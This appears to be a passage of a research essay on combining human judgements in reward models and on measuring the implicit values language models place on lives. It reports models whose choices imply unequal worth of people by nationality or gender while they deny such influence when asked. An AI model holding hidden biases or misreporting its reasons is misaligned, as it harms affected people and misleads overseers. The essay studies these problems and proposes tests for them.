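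An election has a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that a chatbot has a vast space of possible answers and changes while the company collects judgements. These differences are a good reason not to take the comparison with voting too literally, but they also make it harder to know which answers have gained from weak competition.

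### When counting judgements works

The method works well if people disagree only through random mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the random part of people's judgements follows the same pattern for every option, the reward model ranks options by their average utility, except in some unusual cases. A tired rater who sometimes picks the wrong answer has little effect when there are many other raters.

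It works badly when a minority has much more at stake. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a minor inconvenience, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford to go.

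They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The table shows why, since a loss of 5 and a loss of 500 lead to the same judgements. Learning from numerical ratings instead would recover the average, but only if different people's ratings were comparable.

One advantage of ignoring the strength of preferences is that nobody can gain influence by claiming an enormous loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that giving in to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But people can still gain by misreporting their order of preference, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

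### Proposed remedies

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. Designers can tell from a wide range that people's judgements conflict. The researchers tested this on data in which people chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half.

The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. A version that used the low end of each answer's score range made this error for 13 per cent. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The same version did worse than the standard model when it used average scores, so the improvement came from scoring disputed answers cautiously.

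Caution alone doesn't solve the problem of the 100 people. Both options would have a wide range, and the ranges would look the same whether the 40 people lost 5 units or 500.

Other researchers have proposed different rules for combining judgements. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues described a training method that looks for answers people prefer to any alternative more often than not, which here means X. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward model for each group and then train for the group that does worst. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but each group here is unanimous, so their choices between X and Y don't show which group would lose more. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues (2024) fit the rewards to each user. That makes sense for a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, but the hospital needs a single schedule that covers both Ana and Ben.

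A more direct remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. When Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023, raters could say that an answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. This adds the missing information, but raters with equally strong preferences may choose different labels, so the problem of scale use returns.

### Raters who disagree about harm

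The choice of raters matters too, because people disagree about what is harmful. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from reading different conversations. The full dataset covers two countries, five main ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders, which is broad for this kind of data but leaves out most of the world.

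Other surveys have found clear differences. Deepak Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people in 2021 to judge comments from social media. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a comment toxic. In the same year, Jialun Jiang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that people in different countries disagreed about which kinds of harmful content were most severe. For D3CODE, a dataset from 2024, more than 4,000 people from 21 countries rated how offensive about 4,500 sentences were. Their ratings varied by region and were related to their moral values, such as how much they cared about loyalty or purity.

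Suppose one group rates an insult 80 out of 100 for harm and an equally large group rates it 20. The average is 50, regardless of why the groups differ.

| Why the ratings differ | What the average of 50 means |
|---|---|
| The insult hurts the first group more | The average harm, if the raters resemble the people who will read it |
| The first group gives higher numbers for the same harm | A mixture of two habits with numbers |
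| The groups disagree about whether insults of this kind are wrong | A compromise that neither group accepts |

If ratings differ because some people feel the harm more, averaging them gives the right total, but a majority vote may not. For example, if an insult badly hurts one reader in ten and barely bothers the other nine, most raters will call it harmless.

If the difference is in how raters use the scale, its effect depends on whether they all rate the same conversations. When they do, as in the smaller part of DICES, a rater who adds 20 points to every rating doesn't change the ranking, but one who uses more of the scale has more influence on it. When different people rate different conversations, a conversation that happens to get strict raters will look worse than it is. Asking raters to choose between pairs avoids both problems.

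If the difference is moral, more accurate measurement won't resolve it, and the average depends on how many people the company hired from each group. The link with moral values in D3CODE suggests that the difference is partly moral. Kumar's result is harder to interpret, because people who have experienced harassment may find an insult more painful or may recognise a threat that others miss. Raters in these surveys also mostly judge harm to other people, so their answers don't directly measure how much anything hurts them. Calibration questions like those Benjamin and colleagues used could at least show how much of the gap comes from people using the scale differently.

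Some ratings may not express a settled view. In a tiny survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing but were worded differently, yet the average rating shifted by about 18 points. Only one of the two shifts was statistically significant, so the survey mainly shows that the question deserves a proper study.

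### What language models' choices imply about lives

Researchers can also infer weights from a trained model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 language models and 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or saving a child from a terminal illness. They described two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

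They then gave every outcome a utility with an average, μ, and a spread, σ, chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ turns the gap into a probability, which is 50 per cent when the averages are equal. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. Utilities fitted to random answers predicted about 50 per cent.

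To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people. Setting two countries' curves equal shows how many lives in one are worth a given number in the other. *Utility Engineering* (2025), the first version of the paper, reports that GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese below Pakistani ones, although it may deny having such preferences if someone asks it directly.

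There is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers had a pattern. The size of the ratio is much less certain, because logarithms turn small differences in utility into large ratios. Suppose that *a* is 0.2 for both countries and that the square root in the formula is 1. A model that chose one Japanese life over one American life 68 per cent of the time would have a gap of 0.46 and an exchange rate of about 10. If that share fell by nine percentage points, to 59 per cent, the exchange rate would fall to about 3.

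The question is also ambiguous, because it is about which state of the world is preferable and doesn't specify that the people in the other option will die. A model could therefore answer which piece of news is better rather than whom to save.

### Do the ratios survive a change of wording?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's answers favored lives in some countries over others only because it had to choose. Its answers valued the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral option, but the unequal preferences returned on a four-point scale without one.

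This seems to count strongly against the ratio of 10 to 1, but there are two ways to interpret it. GPT-4o may be close to indifferent, so that forcing a choice magnifies a trivial leaning. Or its training may have made it answer that all lives are equal whenever it can, while a real leaning still affects its other decisions. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they swapped the order of the options. A model with no clear preference often picked "A" both times or "B" both times, and they counted this as indifference.

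In the best recent test, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question on its own and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, which isn't surprising because the list ran from nuclear war to a gift of one dollar. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one task as in another. The value of saving a life relative to a large sum of money typically varied by a factor of 1.9.

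In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other three settings. Testing only one setting would not have revealed this variation.

The factor of 2.5 doesn't apply directly to the 10-to-1 ratio, because Trhlik and colleagues compared utilities, while Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives. A ratio of utilities can change greatly when one of them is close to zero. Across the 14 outcomes about human life, the lowest correlation between any two tasks was 0.96 for Claude and 0.42 for Alibaba's Qwen. Claude's ranking of these outcomes was therefore quite stable, although Claude was the most changeable of the five models overall.

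In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium applied a similar method to race and sex and found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that treated the groups roughly equally. The post hasn't been peer reviewed, and its exchange rates have the same weaknesses as the originals.

Wording also affects the advice that models give. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026) tested seven models by describing the same risky choice in terms of either gains or losses. For matched questions, the type of advice changed in 57 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven models showed the effect, and it was larger than the variation from asking the same question again. One explanation is that "200 people will live" and "400 people will die" suggest different baselines, so a user can change the measured harm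 without changing any of the facts.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with better ones. They trained a small model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger language model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. But even an assembly of real citizens would count each vote equally, however much the voter stood to lose, so the 60 people would still outvote the 40.

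### Patients who differ only in their description

Tests on medical cases are closer to the hospital's problem. In these tests, researchers give a model the same symptoms several times and change only the description of the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a test by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who used 1,000 emergency cases, 32 descriptions of each patient and nine models, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

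All nine models changed their recommendations depending on how the patient was described. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQ+. For some LGBTQ+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines didn't explain these differences.

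*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication and more often suggested transferring uninsured patients. Human professionals can misjudge pain in similar ways, and models learn from what people write.

These results show that a patient's group affects the advice, but they don't show that a model gives her harm less weight. Qwen's answers about women could have at least three explanations. The model may mistakenly predict that women are in less pain, it may predict the same pain but give it less weight, or it may be repeating what doctors usually prescribe. More treatment isn't always better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure harms the patient. Some descriptions of a patient should also change the advice, because an 85-year-old, for example, is more susceptible to many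 injuries than a 20-year-old.

Asking a model whether a patient's group affected its answer isn't a reliable way to find out. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) gave seven models dilemmas that differed only in people's genders, and asked them to report any influence. All seven changed some decisions, and some often did so while reporting that gender had no influence. The effect was stronger in close dilemmas. A slight difference in weights would produce this pattern, because it can only change close decisions, but so would random variation.

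### Tests of a stable weighting

A better test would find the point at which a model's choice switches. The hospital could have the model choose between preventing a harm that Ana rates 2 and preventing a harm that Ben rates 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. If it switches from protecting Ana to protecting Ben once his rating passes 4, then 2*w* = 4, and one of Ana's points counts as two of Ben's.

The hospital could then repeat the test with the options in reverse order, with a neutral answer available, with losses described as gains, and as part of different tasks. If the switching point stayed at 4, the model would have a stable weight. If it moved between 3 and 4, *w* would lie between 1.5 and 2. That would be precise enough to choose between the three schedules, because C is best whenever *w* is above a half. But if the switching point sometimes fell to 0.8, *w* would fall to 0.4, and the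 model's choice between B and C would depend on how the question was worded.

The weights should also be consistent with each other. If a model counts one of Ana's points as two of Ben's, and one of Ben's as three of a third patient's, it should count one of Ana's as six of the third patient's when asked about that pair directly. Exchange rates calculated from a single set of utilities always pass this test, so researchers would have to run it by asking the model new questions about each pair.

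To separate weights from predictions, the hospital could have the model estimate each patient's pain and lost function before it makes a recommendation. If swapping the patients' descriptions changes the estimates, the model's predictions differ between the patients, and doctors can check whether those predictions are right. If only the recommendation changes, that is much better evidence of an unequal weight. The swaps should include combinations of features, because an effect might appear only for, say, older Black women. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) looked at sex and race together in emergency cases for a similar reason.

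Finally, the hospital should run the model on realistic schedules with many patients and work out which weights would explain its decisions. A model that answers A-or-B questions consistently may still behave differently when given a full waiting list, medical notes and a deadline.
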